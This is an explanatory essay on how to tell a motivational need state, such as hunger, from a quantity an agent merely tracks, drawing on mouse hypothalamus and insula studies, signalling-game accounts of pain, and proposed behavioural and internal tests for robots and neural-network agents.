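# How to tell a motivational need state from a quantity an agent merely tracks

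## What separates needing something from keeping track of it?

A motivational need state is an internal condition, such as hunger or thirst, that grows when an animal runs short of something and changes what the animal seeks until the shortage ends. Many artificial agents, meaning programs and robots that choose actions to achieve an objective, keep an exact internal record of how much energy, money, time or memory they have left, but this record may have none of the effects that hunger has.

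Consider a delivery robot that stores its battery level as a number. In one version, the software only records the number in a maintenance log, so the robot drives until the battery runs out. In a second, the route planner uses the number to add a charging stop whenever the next delivery would otherwise drain the battery. In a third, a low number changes nearly everything the robot does. It picks streets that pass a charger, cuts short its exchanges with customers and turns down a well-paid job across town, even on days when the remaining charge would cover every job on its list.

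A *need* is a shortfall of a resource below the level the agent requires, whether or not the agent registers it. A *tracked quantity* is an internal variable that carries information about the level of a resource, whether or not it affects behaviour. A *need state* is an internal state that rises with a shortfall and itself changes what the agent pursues, across many contexts, until the shortfall is gone. When their batteries run low, all three robots have a need and a tracked quantity, but only the robot that turns down the job across town has a need state. A robot whose gauge is stuck at "nearly empty" may also have a need state without a need.

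The robot with the route planner is a *tracking planner*, an agent that tracks the level of a resource and uses that information only when the level affects its objectives. It is the hard comparison case because it also drives to the charger at sensible times.

To tell whether an internal variable *x* is a need state, a researcher has to change either the battery level *b* or *x* itself and watch what follows. Recording both for a week can show that *x* follows *b*, but this correlation is the same in all three robots. Whether *x* is a need state depends on how it affects behaviour. Correlating *x* with behaviour doesn't settle this either, because the tracking planner also visits the charger more when *x* is low. So would a robot that went to the charger every evening on a timer, since evening is when batteries are low, yet an engineer could delete *x* from that robot without changing what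 it does.

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty with pleasure. Sweet tastes, cocaine, money and smiling faces all raise activity in many brain structures, but Berridge (2012), in *Contributions of Philip Teitelbaum to affective neuroscience*, proposes that the brain "contains more codes than causes" for any psychological function. To find the causes, Berridge and colleagues stimulated candidate sites in rats and watched whether the animals' facial reactions to sugar became more positive. Only a few tiny sites had this effect, including spots of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, two structures deep in the forebrain. On Berridge's account, activity in the other structures signals pleasure but serves a different function, such as learning about the pleasant thing or remembering it.

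### Three proposals from animal research

Berridge recounts that through the 1960s psychologists mostly thought of motivation as a "drive", the older word for a need state. Some of them used the word only as a label for correlations between inputs and outputs. "Thirst", for example, linked water deprivation and heat to drinking more and working harder for a sip. By that standard a housefly has a hunger drive. One reflex starts the fly eating when it lands on food, another stops it when its stomach is full, and its hunger is the balance between the two.

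The psychologist Philip Teitelbaum thought this standard was too weak. He required that an animal learn a new act to gain the goal, such as pressing a bar for food. Because the experimenter can choose any act the animal is able to do, neither a reflex nor an inherited movement pattern can have prepared the animal for it. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, a paper on farm animal welfare, also argues that approach alone proves little, since bacteria move up chemical gradients and plants grow towards light. It proposes teaching the animal one arbitrary response, such as pressing a lever down or circling one way, and then testing whether the animal will learn the exact opposite.

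Pressing a bar for food is evidence of motivation only while the pressing depends on the food's value to the animal. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, points out that a heavily practised act turns into a habit. Early in learning, an animal that has eaten its fill of the reward food stops working for it. Once the habit has set in, the sight of the usual stimulus triggers the act even when the food is worth nothing to the animal.

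Teitelbaum's criterion has a bigger gap when applied to artificial agents, because a planner can easily produce arbitrary acts. If the charger opens only after the robot has turned in a circle, and the route planner has that information, the robot will turn in a circle. The criterion separates motivation from reflex, which people confused at the time, but it doesn't rule out a planner that merely tracks a quantity.

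Roy Wise, writing in the journal *Psychobiology*, started from two other complaints. Some earlier definitions of motivation were trivial, because they failed to mark off behaviour that calls for a motive from behaviour that does not. Others were circular: the rat eats because it is hungry, and the evidence that it is hungry is that it eats. Wise proposed that a motivational state changes how strongly an animal responds to a cue and never takes the place of the cue. A crude way to write this is

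response = *g*(*x*) × *c*

where *c* is the strength of the cue and *g* is a gain, or multiplier, that depends on the state *x*. With no cue there is no response, however hungry the animal. With a cue present, the state sets how much response it draws. To escape the circle Wise added a physiological criterion, that hormones and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how strongly nerve cells respond to other signals) make up the mechanism.

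*A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) describes a clear example in fruit flies. Hunger raises the background activity of certain neurons that release dopamine. The dopamine reaches the endings of the nerve cells that taste sugar, and those cells then respond more strongly to sugar, though sugar must still be present to trigger the response. A hungry fly like this meets both Wise's behavioural and chemical criteria, but if it has only feeding reflexes, it does not meet Teitelbaum's.

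Search is hard to fit into the formula because a hungry animal sets off before any food is in view, so it is unclear which cues its hunger is amplifying. Blackburn and Pfaus (1988) discuss the wider question of whether modulation is the right idea at all in *Is motivation really modulation?* The chemical half of Wise's definition doesn't apply to robots, which have no hormones, but the behavioural half does, and it is the useful half. A planner that merely tracks its battery level uses it to work out which plans will succeed, while a robot with a need state also uses it to scale its responses to things around it.

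Anderson and Adolphs had emotion in mind, and they wanted criteria that would work for a worm or a fly (or, in their own thought experiment, a Martian) with no human face or human brain to compare. They listed four marks of an emotion-like state:

- Valence: opposed states produce opposed behaviour, most simply approach and withdrawal.
- Scalability: the state comes in degrees. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, give the example of a food-deprived rat, which is likely to press a lever faster for food, or to keep pressing for longer.
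- Persistence: the state outlasts whatever set it off, as when repeated puffs of air leave fruit flies moving about more than usual.
- Generalization: a state that one stimulus produces alters the response to others. Honeybees that experimenters had shaken vigorously went on to treat an ambiguous smell as bad news.

A simple reflex stays tied to its trigger, so it lacks most of these features. Researchers still use the list. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* reports that the longer flies were socially isolated, sexually deprived or mechanically shocked, the more their movement around an open arena changed. Most of the treatments came before the arena test, so in those cases the effect outlasted its cause.

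A list of features drawn up for emotions may also apply to hunger. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, would not call hunger or thirst an emotion, because neither is about a stimulus in the environment, but allows that they share some of the features and calls the current list provisional. Barrett (2019) remarked of Adolphs and Anderson's work that a reader could put "bodily control" wherever they discuss the neurobiology of emotion, and most of the sentences would keep their meaning. Barrett meant this as a criticism, but it gives some reason to apply the list to hunger, because hunger's job is to control the body's supplies.

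Anderson and Adolphs also distinguish these states from feelings. They note that biologists have learned a great deal about vision from studying animals without first explaining conscious visual experience. Adolphs adds that setting aside the question of experience does not mean deciding that animals have none. Tests for a need state likewise measure what the state does, and their results leave open whether the agent feels anything.

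### Some terms from machine learning

Most of the artificial agents in question run on neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. A training procedure tunes the numbers, either on examples or by trial and error. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. *Reward* is a number that the training procedure assigns to outcomes, and the procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to high reward more likely. Reward differs from food because a finished agent often runs with no reward signal, and a high score in training does not show that any shortfall inside the agent has closed.

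An *episode* is one run of an agent from start to reset, such as a game, a task or a conversation. A language model's *context window* is the text it can process at once. Text that has dropped out of the window cannot affect the next output unless another system has stored it and puts it back in.

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A *probe* is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a quantity, such as the battery level, from those activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, which is the same kind of evidence as the correlation between *x* and *b*. *Clamping* means holding an internal variable or a sensor reading fixed while the true level changes. *Steering* means adding a direction, which is a chosen pattern of increases and decreases, to a network's activations to see how its behaviour changes.

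### The tests

All the tests require creating a shortfall on purpose. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, a primer for bioengineers who build new kinds of organism, suggests depriving the organism of some commodity. For a robot, that means draining the battery. Four of the tests then rely only on observing the agent's behaviour, and one involves examining its internal workings.

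- Influence in unrelated contexts: the experimenter creates a shortfall and sets a task on which the resource has no bearing, and the agent passes if its choices in that task shift and fails if they stay as they were.
- Satiation and reversal: the experimenter removes the shortfall and later restores it, and the agent passes if the changed behaviour fades and then comes back, and fails if it carries on regardless or never returns.
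- Competition with other objectives: the experimenter makes relief of the shortfall costly to some other objective, and the agent passes if it pays more of that cost as the shortfall grows, and fails if it pays only when the other objective itself requires the resource.
- Persistence: the experimenter takes away the signal that announced the shortfall, or starts a new episode, while the shortfall remains, and the agent passes if the changed behaviour continues and fails if it ends with the signal or the reset.
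- The internal test: the researcher clamps or steers the internal variable so that it disagrees with the true level, and the variable passes if the behaviour in the other tests follows it, and fails if that behaviour follows the true level or does not move.

These tests draw on older proposals. The test in unrelated contexts comes from generalization, and the persistence test keeps its original name. Satiation and reversal help distinguish needs from habits, since a habit continues after the animal is full. The competition test takes Teitelbaum's idea, in Berridge's wording, that a motivated creature will "do most anything to gain the goal", and measures how much the agent will give up. It also covers scalability, since that amount should rise with the shortfall. Valence has no test of its own because a planner that merely tracks its charge approaches chargers as reliably as a hungry animal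 approaches food.

Persistence and satiation are compatible, though they may seem to conflict. A need state should continue after the warning light goes off if the shortage remains, and end once the shortage does. If a robot kept turning down distant jobs on a full battery, something would be wrong with it, and whatever was causing the refusals would not be working as hunger does.

The internal test needs the most careful interpretation. Suppose an engineer fixes the tracking planner's battery reading at "nearly empty" while the battery is full. The planner will drive to the charger, but this doesn't show a need state, because any planner acts on the readings it has, including false ones. To tell the difference, the engineer has to check whether the false reading also changes what the robot does when charge makes no difference to the job.

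## Do the two come apart inside an animal's brain?

Neuroscientists can run the internal test on hunger. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, contains cells that become more active as a mouse runs short of food. Researchers call them AgRP neurons, after agouti-related peptide, a molecule they release. If a researcher switches these neurons on in a mouse that has eaten its fill, the mouse seeks food again even though its body doesn't need any. Other brain signals may then either change to match the artificial hunger or continue to reflect the body's actual state.

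### Hungry behaviour in a sated mouse

One signal that tracks the body's state is in the insular cortex, or insula, which contains the first cortical area to receive signals from the stomach, heart and other organs. Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, imaged neurons there while hungry mice ate and thirsty mice drank. They recorded hundreds of individual cells, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers demonstrate how the brain assesses and predicts physiological states* (2020). In a mouse that had gone many hours without food, the cells had one overall pattern of ongoing activity. As the mouse ate, that pattern shifted over hours to one associated with satiety. The shift followed the body's gradual return to balance and did not depend on changes in the mouse's behaviour. The pattern for thirst was clearly different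 from the one for hunger.

Prilutski and Livneh (2022), in *Physiological needs*, describe how a pattern across many cells can yield a single reading. Treat the activity of *n* cells as a point **a** in a space of *n* dimensions, and find the direction **d** that leads from the typical sated pattern to the typical hungry one. The reading is the point's position along that direction:

*r* = **a** · **d**

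This method is much like using a probe on a neural network. During a meal, the insula's activity moved slowly along such an axis from deficiency to repletion. The axis for water deficit was at right angles to the axis for arousal, so a mouse could become more alert without its insula activity moving along the water-deficit axis.

Livneh and colleagues then created hunger artificially. The mice had learned that certain visual cues predicted food or water, but stopped responding to them when sated. Activating the AgRP neurons made sated mice seek food again, and activating "thirst neurons" in the subfornical organ, another small structure deep in the brain, made them seek water again. Throughout, the insula's ongoing activity kept the pattern it shows in sated mice.

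A sated mouse does not seek food, but the same mouse does a little later, when its AgRP neurons are on. Its bodily state and the ongoing pattern in its insula are the same in both cases, so the pattern cannot explain the difference. The pattern still represented the body correctly while the mouse sought food it did not need. In this report's terms, the pattern is a tracked quantity, and whatever makes the mouse seek food lies elsewhere.

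This doesn't show that AgRP activity is a need state, because it may only be a reading that the mouse uses to plan, like the tracking planner's false battery reading. Livneh and colleagues measured food- and water-seeking, where a planner and a hungry animal would behave the same way. *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, which sets artificial hunger against social contact, is closer to an experiment that could distinguish the two.

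The 2020 study also did not test whether a sated mouse would eat if the hungry pattern were imposed on its insula. Mark Andermann, who led the work, told Medical Xpress that the group planned to manipulate insular activity next. Two years later, Prilutski and Livneh still listed this as future work, perhaps using holographic stimulation, which activates chosen cells in a chosen order with patterned light. Without that experiment, we can't rule out that the insula's slow pattern has some smaller influence on eating that strong AgRP stimulation overrides.

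The insula as a whole does more than track quantities. Prilutski and Livneh note that animals need insular activity for a cue to make them look for food. Litvak, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis*, also found a brief burst of insular activity just before a meal. The body needs this burst to release insulin in advance and to handle the glucose and fat from the meal.

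These effects involve the insula's fast activity, which behaves differently from the slow pattern. When a hungry mouse saw a food cue, its insula activity shifted for a few seconds towards the pattern it would show once sated, then went back. In a mouse with artificial hunger, which already had the sated pattern, the cue pushed activity further in the same direction. *Homeostatic circuits selectively gate food cue responses in insular cortex* had earlier reported that responses to food cues disappeared in sated mice and that activating AgRP neurons restored them. So within the same region of cortex, ongoing activity reflects the body's actual state, while responses to cues follow the artificial hunger.

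Some of the fast activity seems to depend little on which resource the animal lacks. *Stereotyped goal-directed manifold dynamics in the insular cortex* describes a decoder, a statistical model that infers events from brain activity, trained only on recordings from thirsty mice. It identified the outcomes of hungry mice's trials with 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 12 to 15 per cent by chance. The same procedure applied to visual areas did no better than chance. Prilutski and Livneh raise the possibility that the insula's predictions come after the animal has chosen what to do, and prepare the body for the result. They suspect that the predictions also inform the choice.

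The slow pattern's independence appears to be unusual. In *Thirst and Drinking Spark Widespread Activity in the Mouse Brain*, Williams describes recordings from about 24,000 neurons in 34 regions as thirsty mice drank their fill. Stimulating one group of sensory cells largely recreated the brain-wide activity of thirst. A researcher who picked a region at random would probably find activity that changed with the artificial thirst, and might conclude that body, signal and behaviour always change together.

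### Predicted deficit and built-up motivation

Livneh and colleagues separated a reading from the activity that sets off food-seeking. Kim, Lee and colleagues went on to divide the second part again. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, start from the idea that an animal should act on the deficit it expects to have as well as the one it has now. They write

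*N*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) + *P*(*t*)

where *D* is the current deficit, which depends on how far the body is from its set point, and *P* is the change the animal predicts from what it sees around it. *P* is negative when a meal is coming and positive when a meal has just slipped away. Kim and colleagues call *N* the animal's "need". Since a need in the sense used here is the shortfall itself, and *N* is something the brain computes, "predicted deficit" is a safer name for it.

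An animal that acted directly on *N* would get in its own way. Once it sets off towards food, it expects to eat, so *N* falls. If *N* drops below the level that triggers action, the animal stops, the meal looks less likely, and *N* climbs again. In the group's simulations, agents that worked this way were slow to reach food. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, motivation, which builds up from the first:

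*M*(*t*) = ∫ [*a* × *N*(*s*) − *Leak*] d*s*, from *t*₀ to *t*

Here *t*₀ is when the animal gains access to the food, *a* sets how quickly motivation builds, and *Leak* is a constant drain. The animal acts once *M* passes a threshold *K*.

In the simulation, *a* was 0.0015, the leak was 0.001 per time step and the threshold was 0.5. If *N* stayed at 1, motivation (*M*) would rise by 0.0005 per step and the agent would start moving after 1,000 steps. If *N* then fell to zero, *M* would fall by 0.001 per step, and the agent would keep moving until *M* dropped below the threshold. At any steady *N* below two-thirds, the leak would exceed what *N* adds, and the agent would never start moving.

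Kim and colleagues proposed that AgRP neurons carry *N* and that a second population, in the lateral hypothalamus at the side of the same region, carries *M*. The cells in this second population have receptors for leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases. The team recorded from each population in fasted mice, using a protein that glows when the cells are active and an optical fibre to collect the light. They tested moments when the two equations give different predictions. In two of the tests, the mouse got closer to food, either by leaving its shelter to fetch a snack or by touching the snack. In the other two, it lost its chance to eat because the experimenter either put a door between it and the food or raised the food tray from 8 to 11 centimetres, so that the mouse stretched for it and gave up.

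| Event | AgRP neurons | Leptin-receptor neurons | AgRP mice (trials) | Leptin-receptor mice (trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse leaves the shelter for food | activity starts to fall | activity starts to rise | 4 (46) | 4 (67) |
| Mouse touches the food | activity starts to fall | activity starts to rise | 4 (32) | 4 (32) |
| Door closes off the food | activity rises | no change | 5 (75) | 4 (60) |
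| Mouse gives up on the high tray | activity rises | activity falls | 4 (20) | 5 (17) |

The team fitted both equations to each set of recordings and compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes each adjustable parameter. The equation for predicted deficit fit the activity of the AgRP neurons better, and the equation for motivation fit that of the leptin-receptor neurons better.

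In the door test, the experimenter chased or pushed the mice back into the shelter before closing the door, and this rough handling alone could affect AgRP neurons. But AgRP activity also rose in the high tray test, where nobody chased the mice away from the tray.

The groups of mice are also very small. If the two equations fitted equally well and only luck decided which scored better in each mouse, the same equation would still score better in all four mice one time in eight. The agreement across four different events is stronger evidence than the result of any one of them. Some of the leptin-receptor data came from the research group's earlier study, so the group already had some of the results that the motivation equation explains.

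A sceptic could also object that the two populations carry only one signal. Most AgRP neurons release a chemical that inhibits other cells. If they inhibit the leptin-receptor neurons strongly enough, the activity of those neurons would just be an inverted copy of the predicted deficit, falling as the deficit rises. Kim and colleagues tested this and found that, in the simple experiments, an inverted predicted deficit explained the activity of the leptin-receptor neurons as well as motivation did.

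They settled it with a longer task. A door opened, the mouse left its shelter, crossed to a snack and ate it, and the experimenter then closed the door. The mouse's motivation has already collapsed by then, so it should stay flat when the door closes, whereas an inverted predicted deficit should fall, because losing access to food raises *N*. The team fitted single trials, 56 from six AgRP mice and 50 from four leptin-receptor mice, and checked each fit on a held-out trial. The upright versions fit better for both populations.

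Stimulating the two populations also had different effects. The team used light to activate one or the other for ten seconds in fed mice that were heading for cheese-flavoured snacks. Eating driven by the leptin-receptor neurons stopped when the light went off, while eating driven by AgRP neurons continued for a while, as expected if motivation takes time to fade. Kim and colleagues caution that artificial stimulation can push neurons outside their natural range.

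### Reading, predicted deficit, motivation to act

Together the two studies suggest three stages. The first is a reading of the body's actual condition, such as the slow pattern in the insula. The second is a predicted deficit, which AgRP neurons seem to carry and which combines that condition with what the animal expects to happen. The third is motivation to act, which the leptin-receptor neurons seem to carry and which builds up once food is within reach and sets the animal moving. When a hungry mouse sets off for a snack it knows is there, the slow pattern stays the same because the stomach is still empty, while the predicted deficit drops and the motivation to act climbs.

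This order describes function, and the wiring does not strictly follow it. Prilutski and Livneh point out that the hypothalamus processes signals from the body at least partly in parallel with the insula, so AgRP neurons need not get their information from the insula. Neither team recorded all three signals in the same animal.

No single signal in this scheme has been shown to fit the whole definition of a need state. The slow pattern rises with a shortfall, but nobody has shown that it changes what the mouse pursues. The leptin-receptor neurons do change what the mouse pursues, but in these experiments their activity climbed only once food was available. AgRP activity comes closest, because it grows with the shortfall and makes the mouse seek food. But it starts to drop before the mouse has swallowed anything, and a need state is supposed to last until the shortfall is gone. The predicted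 deficit and the motivation that builds from it fit the definition better together than either does alone.

The delivery robot's route planner could use the same equation for *N*, adding the robot's present charge to the charge it is predicted to pick up on the way. Kim and colleagues themselves assume that their mice had learned where the food was and acted on that knowledge. The slow build-up and decay of *M* is less like a planner, because a planner can change course as soon as it has a new forecast.

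### Do AgRP neurons carry need or motivation?

Other researchers give AgRP neurons the more active role. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* recorded from individual cells in mice that could eat whenever they liked. The AgRP neurons fired 1.4 times a second in the morning and 7.6 times a second in the afternoon, when the mice were shorter on energy. When food became available to hungry mice, firing dropped but stayed above the level in sated mice. According to the paper, the cells may carry a drive to find food, which shuts off when food appears so the animal can stop searching and start eating. The remaining firing may help sustain the meal.

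AgRP neurons fall quiet within seconds of an animal detecting food, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they drive eating directly. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016) suggests an answer: stimulating the neurons briefly before any food arrives is enough to produce heavy eating afterwards. The build-up of motivation described by Kim and colleagues could be the mechanism for this delayed effect.

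Later work shows that AgRP activity still matters during a meal. *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food* reports that this activity dips with each bout of eating, and that mice eat more when researchers cancel the dips with well-timed stimulation. Both the motivation view and the other view predict this result. On the other view, if *N* stays high through the meal, *M* keeps building and the mouse eats more. Siemian et al. (2021) describe further overlap between hunger and reward. They report that mice will switch on their own AgRP neurons in short bursts when food is within reach, and that AgRP activation strengthens the dopamine response to food.

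Part of the disagreement is over what "motivation" means. Kim and colleagues use the word only for the pursuit of a particular goal that the animal knows it can reach, excluding the urge to explore when no food is in sight. A drive to search should change in many of the same ways as their predicted deficit. Both should fall when the mouse touches food and rise when it loses the food again.

A drive to search should stay high until the search succeeds, while a predicted deficit should fall as soon as success looks likely. AgRP activity began to fall as the mouse left its shelter, which favours the predicted deficit. The evidence isn't decisive, because these mice had learned where the snack was and had little searching to do. A better test would use mice that have to look for food in an unfamiliar place.

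### Information about the body and about the next act

Philosophers have asked a similar question about pain, which is whether it describes damage or tells the animal what to do. In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (2016), Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein treat pain as a message in a signalling game, a model developed by the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. In this game, a sender observes a state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal picks an act. Both do well if the act suits the state. Martínez and Klein put sender and receiver inside one organism and conclude that pain works mainly as a command.

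Klein extends the idea to hunger and thirst on The Brains Blog. On this account, a signal is a command when many different conditions set it off but the same response suits all of them. Many irritants cause itching, for example, and scratching deals with all of them, so an itch leaves its cause uncertain but not the remedy. A signal is a description when one condition sets it off and the right response depends on the circumstances.

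The same approach gives a measure for any internal state *X*. Skyrms measured the information a signal *x* carries in favour of an outcome *y* by how much the signal changes the outcome's probability. Averaging over all signals and outcomes gives

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) × log₂ [*P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y*)]

A researcher computes this twice, once with *Y* as the condition of the body and once with *Y* as what the animal does next, and compares the results.

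In an idealised version of the experiment by Livneh and colleagues, a mouse goes through thirty trials: ten hungry, ten sated, and ten sated with its AgRP neurons switched on. It seeks food in the first and third groups, or twenty of the thirty trials. The insula's slow pattern always matches the body's state, and the AgRP neurons are active exactly when the mouse seeks food. Learning that these neurons are active raises the probability of seeking from two-thirds to one, which gives log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, of information. Learning that they are quiet raises the probability of not seeking from one-third to one, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The neurons are active in two-thirds of the trials and quiet in one-third, so AgRP activity gives an average of 0.92 bits about seeking. The other values are calculated in the same way.

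| Signal | Bits about the body | Bits about food-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Slow pattern in the insula | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| AgRP activity | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Without the ten stimulated trials, every entry in the table would be 1, because the body's state, the slow pattern, the AgRP neurons' activity and the seeking would match on every trial. The measure can distinguish a reading from a motive only after a researcher has intervened to make them differ.

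In *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, Martínez argues that states near the input side of the brain's processing carry more information about the world and states near the output side carry more about what to do next, and expects the shift between them to be gradual. This fits the three stages well. In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) apply the argument to pleasant and unpleasant states in general and find that they are much more informative about behaviour than about the world.

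*Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020) argues that no single type of action is both necessary and sufficient for pain, as a command theory seems to require. The same objection applies to hunger, since a hungry mouse may run, dig, press a lever or wait by a door. If the measure counted movements, hunger would get a low score because it can lead to many different actions, yet that flexibility is what makes it a motive. Grouping actions by their goal, such as food, water or a mate, avoids this problem, but the score then depends on how the researcher sorts the behaviour.

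A signal can also score high for behaviour without being a need state. A nerve cell that drives the jaw muscles carries plenty of information about chewing, but nobody would call its activity hunger. The battery reading of a planner that merely tracks its charge would score high too, because it predicts the planner's trips to the charger.

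## What would a planner that only tracks its battery do on these tests?

A little arithmetic is enough to predict how the tracking planner behaves. Suppose a delivery robot has *n* deliveries left today, each worth 1. If it carries on without charging, it runs flat with probability *p* and loses them all. A detour to the charger takes up the time of *c* deliveries and removes the risk. Carrying on is worth (1 − *p*) × *n* on average, and charging first is worth *n* − *c*, so the robot charges only if

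*p* × *n* > *c*

The battery level enters this calculation only through *p*, the risk of running flat.

| Situation | *p* | *n* | *c* | *p* × *n* | What the robot does | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery, busy day ahead | 0.25 | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | charges | hunger |
| Just after charging | 0.02 | 9 | 1 | 0.18 | delivers | satiation |
| Experimenter drains the battery again | 0.25 | 9 | 1 | 2.25 | charges | reversal |
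| Low battery, distant charger | 0.25 | 10 | 3 | 2.5 | delivers | competition with another objective |
| Low battery, two deliveries left | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | delivers | nothing hunger does |

(The formula treats a freshly charged robot as perfectly safe. Allowing for its remaining 2 per cent risk changes none of these choices.)

An experimenter who drained, charged and drained this robot again would see it seek the charger, stop, and start again, which is enough to pass the plain satiation and reversal test. The robot also passes the competition test. It will give up at most *p* × *n* deliveries for a charge, so with ten deliveries left it will give up 1 at a risk of 0.1, 2.5 at a risk of 0.25 and 5 at a risk of 0.5. The number rises smoothly with the risk, even though the robot has no state resembling hunger. If the robot stores its last battery reading, it will also keep heading for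 the charger after the warning light turns off, and so imitate persistence.

Only the last row of the table distinguishes the planner from an agent with a need state. The battery is just as low as before, but the robot ignores it because little is at stake. A hungry animal stays hungry even when it has little to do that afternoon.

### Making the battery level irrelevant

The experimenter can extend the case in that last row by arranging for a technician to swap the battery before the next job, whatever the robot does. Then *p* is zero at every battery level, and the planner will not take any detour that would set back its deliveries, even slightly. If the level still affects what the robot does, planning for deliveries cannot be the reason.

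This is the *irrelevance form* of a test. The experimenter arranges matters so that the level of the resource affects none of the objectives that the designers gave the agent, then varies the level and measures any influence that remains. Each of the tests has such a form:

- Unrelated contexts: the robot chooses between two sorting jobs at a bench with mains power. The jobs take equally long and one pays slightly better. A tracking planner takes the better-paid job at every battery level.
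- Satiation and reversal: the experimenter repeats that choice with the battery low, full and low again. A need state should shift the choices, release them and shift them again, although charge never mattered.
- Competition: the detour to the charger still costs *c* but gains nothing. The planner's highest price is zero throughout, while a need state should produce a price that rises as the battery falls.
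- Persistence: the gauge shows a low battery and then goes dark, or the robot restarts, with the battery still low. A planner that remembers the reading takes the better-paid job anyway.
- Internal test: an engineer clamps the reading at "nearly empty" with the swap guaranteed. The planner's choices stay where they were.

The influence that remains can be measured as a change in the probability of an action per unit of level:

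*w* = [*P*(*A* | *b* set low) − *P*(*A* | *b* set high)] / (high − low)

Here *A* is an action, such as taking the worse-paid job, and *b* is the battery level, which the experimenter sets. If the robot takes the worse job 30 per cent of the time at 10 per cent charge and 5 per cent of the time at 90 per cent charge, *w* is 0.25 / 80, or about 0.003 per percentage point. For a planner that only tracks its battery, *w* should be zero. The experimenter should try several battery levels, since a need state might appear only when the battery is nearly empty.

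In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove a general result that explains the zero. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. If no open path connects a variable to any objective that the decision can affect, given everything else the agent observes, then at least one optimal policy ignores that variable. But when two options are equally good, an optimal agent may still use its battery level to choose between them, so one of the sorting jobs has to offer a higher reward.

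Their main example also shows how a variable can affect a program's output without being one of its inputs. A university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, school affects grades, and gender affects neither. The best predictor can ignore gender, but it may have an incentive to respond to race, because the school an applicant attended depends partly on race. Similarly, hiding a robot's battery gauge could fail to keep the battery level from affecting its decisions if a weak battery slows the motors and the robot measures its own speed.

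Time gives such a planner another indirect way to pass these tests. Niv (2007), in *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic*, simulated a rat that chooses both its actions and its speed to gain the most reward for the least effort. The rat could press a lever for a 20 per cent chance of cheese, pull a chain for a 20 per cent chance of water, or groom itself. Niv then made it hungry by raising only the value of the cheese. The rat pressed the lever more often, as expected, but it also groomed and pulled the water chain faster.

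The reason is that every second spent grooming delays the next piece of cheese. In a simple version of the trade-off, doing an action in time *t* costs *k*/*t* in effort, and each unit of time is worth *R*. The rat minimises *k*/*t* + *R* × *t*, which gives

*t* = √(*k* / *R*)

If hunger makes time four times as valuable, the rat in Niv's model does everything, including grooming, in half the time. Niv wrote the higher value of cheese into the model, so this rat is not a pure tracking planner, but its faster grooming comes from optimisation alone. A tracking planner whose battery drains while it stands still would also hurry its exchanges with customers when charge was short. Speed is therefore a risky measure, and the two options in an irrelevance test have to take equally long.

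These tests are harder to apply to animals because one need can create another. A robot's battery and memory are easier to keep separate. Psychologists in the 1940s studied the "irrelevant drive", a need that the reward on offer does not relieve. Eninger (1948), in *The Role of an Irrelevant Drive Stimulus*, cites an experiment that led its author, Wilse Webb, to reject the idea that such a drive adds to the strength of a habit. But thirst is hard to make irrelevant to food. Verplanck and Hayes (1953), in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, wrote that "thirsty rats are hungry rats". They left twelve rats for 21 hours with food but no water, and the rats ate only 57 per cent as much as they did with both. When the rats then had an hour with food and water, they ate 5.6 grams, compared with 3.6 grams after a period with both freely available.

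### Other reasons for an influence to remain

A value of *w* above zero rules out a perfect tracking planner. It is not enough to establish a need state, because a crude habit can also produce a value above zero.

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained small agents in grid worlds and then changed one thing at a time. One agent had to find a reward pill at the left or right end of a maze, and throughout its training the type of floor, grass or sand, matched the side the pill was on. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, the agent went to the pill's side only about half the time. When they set the floor instead, in about 99 per cent of runs the agent went to the side that had matched that floor during training. By the measure above, the floor had a very large influence even though it no longer indicated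 where the pill was, but that influence does not show that the agent needs grass.

Another of their experiments is closer to the charging case. A reward sits behind a door that is sometimes closed and can be opened with a key. An agent trained only with closed doors fetched the key with probability 0.996 even when the door was open, while an agent trained with both open and closed doors did so with probability 0.513. Similarly, a robot trained only on days when a low battery was dangerous might keep visiting the charger after somebody had guaranteed the swap.

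The satiation test does not expose such a habit, because a habit triggered by a low reading will stop when the reading rises. Teitelbaum's demand for a new act is more useful here than it was for planners. The experimenter can move the charger, or make it open only after the robot has turned in a circle, and see whether the low reading leads to the new act or the old one. If the reading works as a need state, it should also influence choices that had nothing to do with charging in training. As a control, the experimenter can vary a number that never mattered, such as the last digit of the mileage counter. If that shifts the robot's choices about as much as the battery reading does, the network is just failing to ignore irrelevant inputs.

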